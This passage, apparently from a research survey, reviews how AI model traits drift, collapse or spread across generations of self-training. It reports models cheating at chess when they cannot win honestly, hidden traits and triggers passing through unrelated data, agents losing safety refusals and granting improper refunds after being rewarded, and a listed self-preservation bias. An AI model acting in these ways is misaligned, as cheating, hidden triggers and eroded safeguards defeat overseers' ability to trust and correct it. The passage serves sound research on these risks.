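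Falahati and colleagues tested the theory with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using preferences about answer length. In the case where the preferences conflicted, the owner wanted three or four words and the public wanted five or six. The answers settled at around four words, which is consistent with the theorem but also with an ordinary compromise between the two preferences.

They also prove that when curators' favourites differ, no process of this kind can simultaneously preserve what each side alone likes best, give both sides equal influence and reach the same result from every starting point. In their three regimes, the first property fails whenever the two sides disagree, so giving up one of the others would not restore it, although they present this impossibility theorem as a choice about which property to give up. Outside data might restore it, since the proofs assume that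 the original dataset becomes a vanishing share of the total. The proofs also assume fixed preferences and training that copies the selected distribution exactly.

### When the judge changes with the model

A self-judging model's preferences can change from round to round, because each new model becomes the next judge. People's tastes may also shift as they read more model output. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop in which the curator's preferences move partway towards the model's average output after every round.

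Without outside data, training can reach many different end points. Whichever kind of output starts with a large enough lead, both in the model and in the curator's preferences, eventually replaces all the others, much as an early majority grows under self-reward by log-probability. With enough outside data in every round, there is only one end point, whatever the starting preferences.

Wei and colleagues tested this with an image generator that began with about 10% of its output in each of ten categories. When the simulated curator initially preferred aeroplanes, they made up more than 95% of the images after 20 rounds. When it initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. When 90% of the images in each training batch were real, the categories stayed nearly equal in both cases.

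However, the experiment is a weak test of changing preferences. The curator's taste moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output each round, so the aeroplanes won mainly because the curator had liked them from the beginning, as the older theory predicts. At the level of selectivity Wei and colleagues used, their formula guarantees a single end point only if less than about one training example in ten billion comes from the model. In the experiment, the loop was stable with one in ten, which suggests that the formula is much too cautious.

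### When more human curation makes alignment worse

If the judge determines the direction, adding more human judgement should improve alignment. Zhang and colleagues show that it can fail to do so when two models train on each other's outputs. Language models often do this, because text from one company's model ends up on the web and in other companies' training data.

Zhang and colleagues trained two image generators together, one with simulated curators who liked warm colours and the other with simulated curators who liked cool colours. Half of each model's training data was real and half was curated model output. They then added 2,000 curated images per round for the warm model, which raised the curated share to 60%. This helped when no more than 30% of the warm model's synthetic images came from the cool model. In a setting with a higher proportion, it made the warm model's images worse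 by its own curators' standard, because many of the extra images reflected the other group's taste.

Conflicting preferences are the easier cause to understand, but Zhang and colleagues argue that strong feedback between models can also reverse the effect of curation that points in a helpful direction. In their worked example, a caption model and an image model learn from each other. Human curation pushes the captions towards what users want, but the image model's response pushes them back further, so the captions end up worse at equilibrium than before.

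With the numbers Zhang and colleagues chose for their example, repeated training would move the two models away from that equilibrium, because one of the errors in the feedback grows by a factor of about 1.6 per cycle. Their general theorem requires convergence, so it does not apply to this example. A larger simulation gives better support, since curating one model lowered the alignment of the other when the feedback was strong.

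A company could run into the simpler problem if it collected human-approved corrections for its flattering model while also training on text from a companion chatbot whose users reward warmth. Adding more approved answers could make the problem worse, so the remedy would be to check where they came from.

### Do judges favour their own answers?

Researchers have repeatedly found that language models rate their own answers too highly, although the evidence from 2026 is more divided. Such a bias would give every self-judging loop a built-in direction.

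A judge may pick its own wrong answer because it cannot tell that the answer is wrong. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separates this from favouritism by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge is merely confused, it should choose the replacement about as often. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5%, only 0.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model gave its own wrong answers 62%, which was 19 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers.

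Over 37,448 comparisons, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the apparent bias. Half of the experiments that Roytburg and colleagues repeated no longer showed a statistically significant effect. Larger models tended to keep more of their apparent bias, which is a reason not to dismiss the remaining 10.4%.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models compare their own answers with other models' answers that two outside models had scored as nearly equal in quality. They measured bias as how often a judge chose its own answer minus how often it chose the other model's, counting only choices that stayed the same when the order of the answers was reversed. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured its own answers most, by 31 percentage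 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured other models' answers most, by 23.

A model can score as neutral in this test without judging fairly. One of the three neutral models, a Llama with 3 billion parameters, made a consistent choice in fewer than 1% of cases, whoever had written the answer. Its choices depended mostly on the order of the answers.

The newest results are stronger evidence of favouritism. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight current models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. The effect ranged from 0.32 positions for the smaller of two Qwen models to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the grading criteria hardly changed the effect,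 and telling the judges which model wrote each answer made it slightly smaller.

These judges probably respond to a familiar style or a shared idea of what makes a good answer. Comparing each judge with the rest of the panel controls for answer quality, but it cannot show whether the judge or the panel is right. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers when Ansari and colleagues reported their results.

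In a training loop, the effect of a judge's bias towards its own answers depends more on where the candidates come from than on whether the judge favours those answers because they are its own or because of their style. In self-preference optimisation, one model usually writes all the candidates, so a general preference for that model's work gives no reason to choose one over another. The bias becomes important when developers add outside answers to correct a fault such as flattery. A flattering model that ranks its own style higher may reject the answers meant to restore variety among the candidates. A frozen judge would more likely favour the original model's style, which might even slow drift.

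### Biases that ride along with quality

A judge can also strengthen a trait that it dislikes. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) demonstrated this in *Alignment Tampering* with a harmless bias, mentioning "AI". They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to respond to prompts containing "can you" with both good answers that mentioned AI and poor answers that did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness.

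When two answers had otherwise similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one that didn't mention AI 79.4% of the time. But in the training data, an answer mentioning AI beat one that didn't in 41% of pairs and lost in only 0.1%, because it was usually the better answer. After DPO, the share of answers mentioning AI rose from 19% to 100%. The same happened with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that trains against a separate reward model. Human labellers showed the same pattern as GPT-4.1, so a human judge would not have prevented the increase.

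For selection, the relevant agreement is therefore the overall correlation between the judge's scores and a trait, including any correlation that comes through quality. This means the same judge can increase or decrease a trait depending on what the model writes. Suppose a judge's score is an answer's quality minus 0.2 times its flattery, with both in standard deviations. If flattery and quality have a correlation of 0.5 among the candidates, agreement with flattery is +0.33, and flattery increases even though the judge penalises it. If the correlation is only 0.1, agreement is −0.10 and flattery decreases.

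Hahm and colleagues confirmed that the correlation between bias and answer quality causes the bias to rise. When biased answers were only slightly better, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers raised the bias from 11% to 33%. When biased and unbiased answers were about equally good, the bias did not rise. Nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of particular brands and self-preservation, also became more common under this selection. Using outside reward models that gave low scores to the word "AI" did not stop the increase.

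The main limitation is that Hahm and colleagues deliberately trained the correlation between bias and quality into the model. They leave open whether such a strong correlation arises in ordinary training. A weaker effect did appear in models without the built-in correlation. When they trained one such model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a reward model based on the biased data, its mentions of AI rose from 10% to 21%.

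Attempts to remove the bias usually reduce quality. Two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features held the bias to 59% and 67%, but the models trained with them beat the original in only 64% and 70% of comparisons, against more than 90% for a method that let the bias reach 100%. Collecting new preferences and retraining the reward model after each round eventually slowed the growth of the bias, but the gains in quality slowed too. By then, nearly all the newly collected answers mentioned AI, so the new preference pairs no longer favored answers that did. Hahm and colleagues restarted training from the initial model each time, so this change could reduce the bias. If training instead continued from the biased model, pairs in which both answers show the bias would not train the next model out of it.

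## What is lost when models copy models without selection

A judge can prefer an answer only if the model still produces it, so the permanent loss of an answer matters even when the judge is sound. The simplest way to test whether a series of models can lose answers permanently is to train them without a judge. Each model generates a sample of text or images, the next model trains on all of it, and the process repeats. Researchers call the resulting loss of variety and accuracy model collapse.

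Collapse can happen without any bias. By chance, a sample of 1,000 answers will contain slightly too many of one kind and too few of another, and the next model learns the sample's proportions. This random change is called drift. Common kinds of answer will still appear in the sample, but a kind that usually appears only once or twice may be missing, which leaves the next model no example to learn from.

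### How fast drift removes variety

Geneticists measure diversity, *H*, as the chance that two randomly chosen individuals differ. For a model, it is the chance that two of its answers are of different kinds. Suppose each model exactly reproduces the proportions in a sample of *n* answers from its parent. Two of its answers then trace back to the same training example with probability 1/*n*, in which case they are of the same kind. Otherwise they are as likely to differ as two answers from the parent. Each generation therefore keeps a fraction 1 − 1/*n* of the diversity on average, and after *t* generations

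$$\mathbb{E}[H_t]=H_0\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^t$$

With flattery at 5%, the model's diversity, *H*, is 0.095. With 1,000 answers per generation, expected diversity falls to 0.086 after 100 generations and takes 693 generations to halve. With 100 answers per generation, it falls to 0.035 after 100 generations.

As copying reduces diversity, the average share of flattery across many lineages stays at its initial 5%, but each lineage eventually reaches either 0% or 100%. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the chance of a behaviour taking over equals its initial share, so drift would eliminate flattery in 95% of lineages and make it universal in 5%. A good behaviour that starts at 5% would also have only a 5% chance of taking over.

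A rare item is likely to survive longer if the original data contained more copies of it. According to the formula Suresh and colleagues derive, an item that appeared once has about a 16% chance of surviving ten generations, while one that appeared ten times has an 82% chance. An item that appeared 100 times is almost certain to survive ten generations and has an 86% chance of surviving 100 generations.

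### The dispute over old data

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues brought model collapse to wide attention with a 2024 article in *Nature*. In most of their work, each new model trained only on its predecessor's output. In an early version of the study, they repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125M, on its own text. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) recount in *Position* that the model became worse at predicting real text, then partly recovered and settled at a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Later generations also wrote text that the original model would never have produced.

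Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that collapse stops if developers keep the old data and add model output to it. In *Collapse or Thrive* (2025), Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues compared three ways of handling data. Replacing all the data each round led to collapse. Accumulating it kept the models stable, even though the share of real data fell towards zero. When the data accumulated but each model trained on a fixed-size subset, performance declined slowly.

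The two sides now agree on more than the headlines suggest. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and says that accumulating real data can reduce it. It is still unclear what happens to rare behaviour, because the stability results concern average error. Schaeffer and colleagues, who found eight definitions of collapse across 28 papers, forecast that average performance will not fail catastrophically under realistic conditions, but that models will lose some rare data. They do not know how much or how quickly. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) explains that an average can hide this loss because common cases dominate the score, which can stay steady while rare cases disappear.

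Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that total collapse is too slow to matter. They estimate that, in the simple drift model, the time until only one kind of output remains is proportional to the amount of data multiplied by the entropy, or variety, of the starting distribution. I think they give variety too large a role. By a standard result in genetics, the average time is at most about 2*n* generations, where *n* is the number of examples per generation, however many kinds there are at the start. But with a million examples per generation, that is still two million generations, so their practical conclusion holds.

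Copying also affects values measured on a scale, such as how warm an answer is. If each model fits a bell curve to a sample from the previous one, the spread eventually shrinks to nothing and the average drifts randomly. With 1,000 samples per generation, the average typically moves by about a third of the original standard deviation in 100 generations.

### Language models lose more than drift predicts

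Some of the most dramatic collapses may have come from a software setting. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) studied vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. If the user fixes its random seed, every answer in a batch depends on the same random draws, and the same draws return in the next generation. Phrases that these draws happen to favour then become more common. In a 1.6-billion-parameter StableLM model, the share of unique four-word sequences fell from 98% to 15% in three generations. Changing the seed each generation kept it at 95%.

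Liu and Han found signs of the same fault in the data released with a published collapse study. When they gave every request its own seed, five of their eight models drifted slowly. The other three became incoherent, although their scores for variety stayed high.

Larger models decline more slowly. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 2 models on a billion tokens (word fragments) of their own text in each of three rounds. When the models wrote without a prompt, the 7-billion-parameter model's average test score fell from 59.9 to 58.6, and the 13-billion-parameter model's fell from 65.3 to 63.6. The scores were not consistently related to the variety of the text, and Nakamura and colleagues blame its poor quality instead. Sampling drift should be tiny with a billion tokens, so most of the decline probably came from the models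 learning mistakes in their own text.

*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) supports this conclusion with a test on medical text. It reports that increasing the synthetic data from 5,000 samples per generation to 25,000 by the fourth gave minimal protection. Even with 5,000 samples per generation, drift alone would remove less than 0.1% of *H* in four generations. Drift could still eliminate a rare diagnosis, but not cause a large loss of overall variety.

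Overall diversity can rise while rare items disappear. Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, trained GPT-2 on its own output for nine generations. In samples of 13,000 words, the last model used 24% fewer distinct words than the first, but the chance that two randomly chosen words matched fell by nearly half because the model used its most common words less often. That chance is 1 − *H*, so *H* rose, contrary to the drift formula. Training on human text sometimes also produced fewer distinct words and a higher *H*, so that combination is not a reliable sign of collapse either.

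### How many real examples a lineage needs

*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) uses population genetics to calculate how much real data would stop the loss. The basic model treats what a language model knows as a list of facts, skills and ways of behaving, each with a probability. In each generation, a child model receives *n* samples from its parent and, if the developer chooses, *m* verified samples of real data. The child's probabilities are then set to the proportions of each item in the combined set.

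Without real data, models copying models is exactly the Wright–Fisher process, the standard genetic model of drift, in which each generation is a random sample of the last. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, independently identified the same process in text that models write and then learn from. Gilestro's simulations matched the theoretical decay of diversity to within 0.5%, as expected, because the simulated child copies its sample perfectly.

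Trained networks copy less exactly. Gilestro found that networks generating sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen, and so collapsed more slowly than drift predicts. An image generator instead concentrated on its most common outputs and collapsed faster. It was first trained on handwritten digits in thirty varieties (ten digits in three stroke thicknesses), some of them rare. Gilestro then trained a fresh copy on the previous copy's images in each of fifteen generations. Only one variety remained at the end, but all thirty survived when about 10% of each generation's training images were real digits.

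With real data in every generation, diversity settles at a level that Gilestro calculates exactly. When real samples are a small minority, the result is close to

$$H_{\text{eq}}\approx H^{*}\,\frac{2m}{2m+1}$$

where *H*\* is the diversity of the real data. One real sample per generation therefore keeps two thirds of the diversity, and ten keep 95%. The size of the rest of the training set drops out of the formula, so the number of real samples matters and their share does not. Ten are 5% of a set of 200 and 0.0005% of a set of two million, but they preserve the same diversity.

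We can see why by tracing two of the model's answers back through the generations. In each generation, the chance that both came from the same training example is about 1/*n*, and the chance that at least one came from real data is about 2*m*/*n*. We are therefore 2*m* times as likely to reach real data first as a shared example, whatever *n* is. With a larger training set, answers come from real data less often, but drift slows by the same factor.

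This helps to explain why accumulating data works even as the share of real data shrinks. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) gives a schedule on which that share falls to zero and the error still vanishes. When the share reaches its hundredth value, 1% of 10,000 samples are real, which is 100 samples, and the number of real samples keeps growing.

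Gilestro's curve has no threshold. Each additional real sample preserves a little more diversity, so any minimum a developer sets is a choice about how much loss to accept. The image generator needed about twice the basic model's share of real data to keep its variety, because it was biased towards common outputs. The main experiments with trained networks varied the share of real data, so they don't isolate the effect of the number of real samples. Gilestro cites separate evidence for that effect, in which about 250 documents were enough to teach a rare behaviour to models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the larger models trained on far more text.

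Even when 95% of diversity is kept, the frequency of a single trait can vary widely between lineages. Suppose 5% of the real answers are flattering. With one real answer per generation, the share of flattering answers in different lineages would vary around 5% with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. Ten real answers per generation would reduce this to about 5 points, and 100 to about 1.5. A developer who cares about one value therefore needs many more real examples than one who only wants to preserve variety.

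### The price of protecting one rare item

Gilestro calculates the cost of protecting a single item separately. An item with frequency *p* appears at least once among *m* random real samples with probability

$$1-e^{-mp}$$

If an item makes up one in 10,000 real samples, drawing 10,000 real samples per generation gives it only a 63% chance of appearing in each generation. If it appears only once, it can still be lost when the next generation draws its own sample. Ten random real samples per generation are enough to keep 95% of overall diversity, but they would include the item only about once in 1,000 generations.

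Choosing the real data deliberately greatly reduces how much is needed. Gilestro divided 1,000 items into ten topics and compared two ways of allocating the same amount of real data. Concentrating it on one topic preserved about half of that topic's rare items, whereas spreading it across all ten preserved 7%.

Training on the averaged output of several parents does not help preserve rare behaviours. If only one of four parents still has a rare behaviour, averaging cuts its frequency to a quarter. Gilestro proves that, when a behaviour is very rare, the child is no more likely to inherit it than if it had copied one parent at random. Copying each behaviour from the parent that shows it most strongly would help, but someone must first verify which parent is right.

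### Losses that last

Adding real data works only while the developer knows which data are real. In one of Gilestro's simulations, a population's collapsed output became its new reference, and the population never recovered the lost items, whatever real data it received afterwards. In the basic model, a genuine example of a lost item would bring it back, so the false reference presumably determined what counted as real. A developer who used a flattering model's answers as the new standard for good behaviour would make the same mistake.

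Lost behaviour may also be recoverable from a saved ancestor. Gilestro tested merging, which averages the weights of two models, in three lineages built on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each lineage learned a new skill in each of six generations and also practised on stored examples of its old skills. Merging with another lineage every generation eventually reduced average accuracy from 65% to 27%. Merging with the lineage's own ancestor from three generations earlier left average accuracy at 66%.

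Merging with an ancestor was clearly safer than merging with a contemporary, probably because the ancestor had learned nothing that conflicted with its descendant's behavior. Two contemporaries might have learned different formats for the same kind of question, such as "yes" or "no" in one and "1" or "2" in the other. But lineages that never merged reached 80%, so merging with an ancestor did less damage without providing a benefit. The stored examples had already prevented most forgetting, so there was little for an ancestor to restore.

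Gilestro compares permanent losses to clicks of Muller's ratchet but states that the study does not model the ratchet's mutational mechanism. The basic model shows how a lineage can lose a behaviour it already had, but does not give a rate at which new deviations would appear and accumulate.

### Would a rare refusal disappear?

Suppose one request in 10,000 asks for help with an unusual kind of harm, and the intended value is to refuse. A training set of 4,000 answers to randomly chosen requests would contain no such refusal 67% of the time. In Gilestro's basic model without real data, a single training set with no such refusal would eliminate it permanently.

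A language model would probably keep it for longer. In self-preference optimisation, the next model usually starts from its parent's weights, so it may keep an answer that is missing from the training set. A model in the habit of refusing common harmful requests may also refuse an unusual one without having seen an example, much as Gilestro's sequence networks gave probability to items they had never seen. The greater danger is then that copying errors weaken the habit.

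Developers usually choose the prompts, so they could also make this request less rare by including it in every generation. Refusal would be the common response to that prompt, and drift is unlikely to remove a common response. Developers could write a handful of examples instead of checking 10,000 random ones.

A refusal is more like a rare item when developers train a fresh model only on its predecessor's text, or when the refusal is an exception to the model's general habits. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which compared the answers of 105 language models, describes rare answers as dormant, meaning that the models have the words for them but seldom produce them. A successor that inherits the weights might still be able to give such an answer, but one trained only on the text would probably never see it.

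None of these experiments measured refusals, and the nearest evidence comes from images of handbags. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) repeatedly trained an image generator on a mixture of real pictures and its own output, some of which they had deliberately distorted. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The distortion had pushed other images into the category and spread the real bags away from its centre. Similarly, a model could refuse as often as before but refuse fewer dangerous requests and more harmless ones that resemble them, and a developer who only counted refusals would not notice.

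## What experiments show about traits, safety and bias across generations

Small deviations can build up in a lineage only if each model passes its own on to the next. Developers can screen the training data to try to prevent this, for instance by deleting every flattering answer before the next model trains, but experiments on a phenomenon called subliminal learning show that such screening can fail.

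### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that was not a number, then trained a second copy of the original model on the sequences. The second model named owls as its favourite animal more often than before, although the sequences never mentioned owls.

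The likely reason is that a preference for owls also slightly changes which numbers the first model (the teacher) writes. When the second model (the student) is trained to imitate those numbers, its weights change in similar ways if both models started from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this. They showed that when the two models share starting weights, a small enough step of imitation on any data cannot move the student away from the teacher. The preference did not transfer when the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model. In most self-training loops, the student starts as a copy of the teacher, so the condition of shared starting weights is met.

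It is less clear how much this matters outside the laboratory. Most of the experiments use low-rank training, which keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues note in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) that one research group no longer saw the effect when it trained all the weights, and another found it reliably only with low-rank training.

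### Ten generations of owls

Vo and colleagues also followed a trait through ten generations, where earlier work had stopped at one. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, each on 90 examples that answered open questions by naming the owl. Each copy then continued 30,000 number sequences, and a filter kept only the answers made of digits and punctuation. A fresh copy of the original model trained on the remaining answers and wrote new ones for the next generation, without a judge comparing answers at any stage.

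The researchers measured the trait by asking every model 20 questions about choosing an animal and counting the answers that mentioned owls. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers, while the first model in each of the three lineages always did. The rate fell to 55.6% after one generation of training on numbers and to 21.1% after ten, when the three lineages ranged from 18% to 25%. The decline slowed, with each model keeping about 86% of its predecessor's rate between generations one and five and about 93% between five and ten.

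They also measured how far each model's internal activity had shifted from the original model's, in the direction that the first models of the other two lineages had shifted. This shift shrank more slowly, and in generation ten it was still 57.5% of the first models' level. If the trend continued, it would be 45% of that level in generation 100. But ten generations are too few to tell whether the trait is slowly fading towards zero or settling above it.

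The two measures diverged when the experimenters changed the system prompt, a standing instruction that a model reads before each conversation. All the training on numbers had used Qwen's default system prompt. With an empty one, the generation-ten models never mentioned owls in 180 answers, while the first models still did so 75% to 87% of the time. The internal reading still stayed positive on every question in all three lineages.

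Vo and colleagues then tested whether this hidden remnant could still produce the behaviour. They measured the difference in internal activity between a generation-ten model and the original model, then steered the original model by adding that difference to its activity as it answered. At the strongest setting, with the system prompt still empty, the original model mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers. Steering with the difference from a lineage that had never had the preference produced no mentions of owls. The generation-ten models had therefore kept something that could bring the trait back, though the experiment does not show that the trait would return without steering.

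If the flattering model trains under one system prompt and a developer tests it under another, the developer might measure 0% flattery and then use the model as the parent of the next generation. That could be a serious mistake, though Vo and colleagues leave open whether a parent that never shows a trait in tests can still pass it on.

The decay curve is hard to apply to other lineages. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three lineages because their first models produced many usable sequences. Among eight first models that differed only in their random seed, the share of answers that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. In a lineage whose first model mostly wrote words, the trait did not reach the students.

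It matters even more that every generation restarted from the original model. A student could therefore inherit only what the numbers transmitted, and otherwise behaved like the original. When a model instead starts from its predecessor's weights, flattery persists unless training removes it.

### Skills, triggers and cheating

A fondness for owls is a simple trait that a single sentence in a prompt can produce. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more complicated traits, such as flattering only certain users or cheating only when nobody is checking, can also pass from teacher to student through unrelated data. Each experiment used one generation of copying, and every student showed the trait less strongly than its teacher.

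In one test, the teacher had learned to count letters in a list of words. A student trained on its answers to unrelated instructions improved from 27.3% to 59.8% on the counting task, compared with 95.2% for the teacher. In another test, the teacher cheated at chess games it could not win honestly. A student trained only on the teacher's number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. In both tests, the student moved about halfway from the untrained model's result to the teacher's.

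A third teacher answered in French if the prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. Its student, trained only on numbers, answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names. The student therefore learned both the behaviour and its trigger. This is the more worrying result for the flattering model, because its habit may also depend on a trigger, such as a user sharing a poem.

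In the most demanding test, the student had to learn to predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network, a skill it lacked entirely. Its predictions explained 38% of the variation in those outputs, more than the 27% that a simple linear formula could explain. This worked only when the student trained on the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word. When it trained on the words the teacher had written, it learned the format of the answers but nothing about their content.

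A trait can also change as it passes from teacher to student. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how much each of 30 related preferences grew in a student when its teacher had one of them. For example, a teacher that loved emerald could make its student favour green more than emerald. In 75.3% of 900 tests, at least one other preference grew more than the teacher's own.

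That figure still means that students inherit the specific trait more than chance would predict, along with its neighbours. If the teacher's preference had no special influence, one of the other 29 would come out ahead about 97% of the time. The owl experiment counted only owls, so part of the measured decline could be a shift towards other birds. Similarly, a developer who counted only praise for faulty reasoning might not notice that later generations had shifted towards excessive reassurance.

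### Copying a model and preferring the newest one

Roe and colleagues studied the more ordinary case, in which the trait is openly displayed in the training text rather than hidden as in the number experiments. They gave each model one of seven traits, including sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree), mystical bliss, superstitious optimism and contempt for humanity. Another model scored each trait from 1 to 100.

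In the simplest version of the experiment, each generation was a fresh copy of the initial model trained on the previous generation's answers to questions about personal dilemmas. Traits mostly persisted or faded. With 250 or more answers per generation, bliss stayed roughly constant, and in one set of runs it persisted for at least 20 generations without growing. Superstitious optimism grew in runs that began with 24 examples of it, but with two more examples, it fell almost to zero by the sixth generation.

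Growth was also hard to reproduce. When Roe and colleagues reran the later generations of four cases with new random seeds, growth recurred in five of ten attempts for sycophancy and none of ten for optimism. When they also retrained the first model, growth never recurred. In a similar experiment with free-form documents instead of answers, traits grew in only 12 of 270 runs. The models that developed stronger traits usually wrote worse, and the most optimistic one eventually produced little except lucky emojis.

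These results count against the idea that copying alone makes deviations compound. They are less informative about small deviations, because the traits were deliberate and conspicuous from the start, and because Roe and colleagues counted a trait as growing only if it gained at least 15 points in the fourth generation or later. A deviation that gained half a point per generation would not have met that threshold.

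When Roe and colleagues used preference training instead, optimism and bliss grew across a wide range of settings, in some runs to an extreme level. Each model started from its predecessor's weights and was trained to prefer the predecessor's answers to the initial model's. The models stayed mostly coherent, although their sentences became much shorter. A developer would therefore be most likely to keep using a model with shifted values in this version of the experiment.

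The growth comes from the rule for choosing answers, which prefers the latest model's answer to the initial model's. Suppose the initial model flatters 5% of the time and the latest one 10%. A pair will contain a flattering new answer and an honest old one 9.5% of the time, and the reverse 4.5% of the time. The flattering answer is therefore chosen in 68% of the pairs where the two differ, even though nobody has expressed an opinion about flattery. If both models flattered 5% of the time, it would be chosen in exactly half. So training rewards any difference from the initial model, including one that arose by chance.

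When they instead restarted from the initial model in each generation, the traits mostly stopped growing. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and growth there stopped after the second generation. The experiment shows the effect that consistently preferring the newest answer can have. Real judges do not always prefer the newest answer, so a typical self-judging loop may behave differently. Roe and colleagues suggest that users could have a similar effect by consistently rewarding agreeable answers, but they did not test sycophancy in this version.

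### Safety when nobody scores it

Several self-training methods improve a model's reasoning without any attempt to preserve its safety. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured how safety changed under three of them. In Absolute-Zero, one model invents coding tasks and learns to solve them. In AgentGen, a model creates simulated environments and planning tasks for training an agent. SEAgent learns to operate a computer by practising on tasks chosen in response to its recent failures.

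All the models trained with Absolute-Zero or AgentGen became less safe on the tests they took. SEAgent became less safe in most categories of risk. After training, it carried out some harmful instructions it had previously refused and no longer avoided phishing websites. Shao and colleagues observed these declines in safety even when the models' self-written training data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

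To see how the loss of safety developed, the researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models with Absolute-Zero for 200 steps and tested safety every ten steps. At each step, a model writes answers, receives scores and has its weights updated, so each step is a very small generation. Safety declined gradually throughout the run. These results are more direct evidence of accumulation than a before-and-after comparison because they cover the intermediate models.

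Shao and colleagues then tried to repair one of the models with a short period of safety training. The share of safe answers rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. They deliberately kept the training light, so the result is weak evidence of what a more thorough repair could achieve.

Changes outside the weights also made agents much less safe. A coding agent built on a 480-billion-parameter model kept notes on strategies from its past work. After three rounds, its refusal rate for harmful requests had fallen from 99.4% to 54.4%, although its weights were the same. In a simulated customer-service job, another agent remained safe for 50 rounds, then abruptly became unsafe after it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds please customers. Errors of this kind should be easier to undo than errors in the weights, since developers can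 delete the memory. In a related test, none of the models behaved unsafely without a memory.

In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) trained three small models from different families for 500 steps with Absolute-Zero and EVOL-RL, which rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority answer and for reasoning in new ways. At the start, the models refused 96% to 99% of 520 harmful requests. Their refusal rates fell by 15 to 20 percentage points within the first 200 steps, then levelled off at about 70% to 75%.

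The two-way error model used earlier for covert flattery could explain the plateau. It reproduces both the early fall and the final level if each step turns about 0.16% of refusals into compliance and 0.42% of compliant answers back into refusals. If this explanation is right, longer training would do little further damage. But the curve would also flatten if the updates shrank as the models mastered their tasks, and harder tasks could then restart the decline. Liu, Fu and Ho expect longer training to make safety worse, though their 500-step curves do not show this.

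None of these loops selected for safety. Models were rewarded for solving tasks, and refusals did not affect the reward. Biologists call this relaxed selection, and it probably explains why bacteria surrounded by amino acids lose the ability to make them. The safety experiments show how quickly a value can deteriorate when training neither rewards nor penalises it, but they do not test self-preference optimisation.

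Relaxed selection may not be the whole explanation either. Training that rewards completed tasks could also select against refusal by teaching a general habit of complying. The agreement between three model families does not settle this, because a model that already refuses almost all harmful requests has little room to change except by refusing fewer of them.

The self-judging model in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues became slightly safer when nobody corrupted its verdicts. When Liu, Fu and Ho added a separate model that penalised unsafe answers, safety declined less, but ability also improved less.

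Their own remedy protects the model's internal features instead of scoring its answers. They identified a "safety circuit", a set of features (1.2% to 1.8% of those they could measure) whose activity makes refusals more likely. Switching the circuit off in the Llama model cut the refusal rate from 96.2% to 48.7%. They then penalised any change in the circuit's activity during training. The refusal rate stayed above 95%, including in a run of up to 5,000 steps with a larger model, and ability improved about as much as it did without the penalty.

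The penalty's side effects are harder to judge because the article gives its strength as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another. With the Llama model, a strength of 0.5 produced a refusal rate of only about 90%, so the 95% figure probably comes from a strength of 0.8. At that strength, the model also refused some harmless requests, though fewer than 18%.

### Gender and political bias

Social bias allows a different kind of test, because models usually acquire it from human text without an experimenter planting it. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on 27,752 short biographies. They measured how differently it recognised the same profession in men's and women's biographies, with zero meaning no difference. The gap rose from 10.3 before training to 13.2 after training on the human-written biographies.

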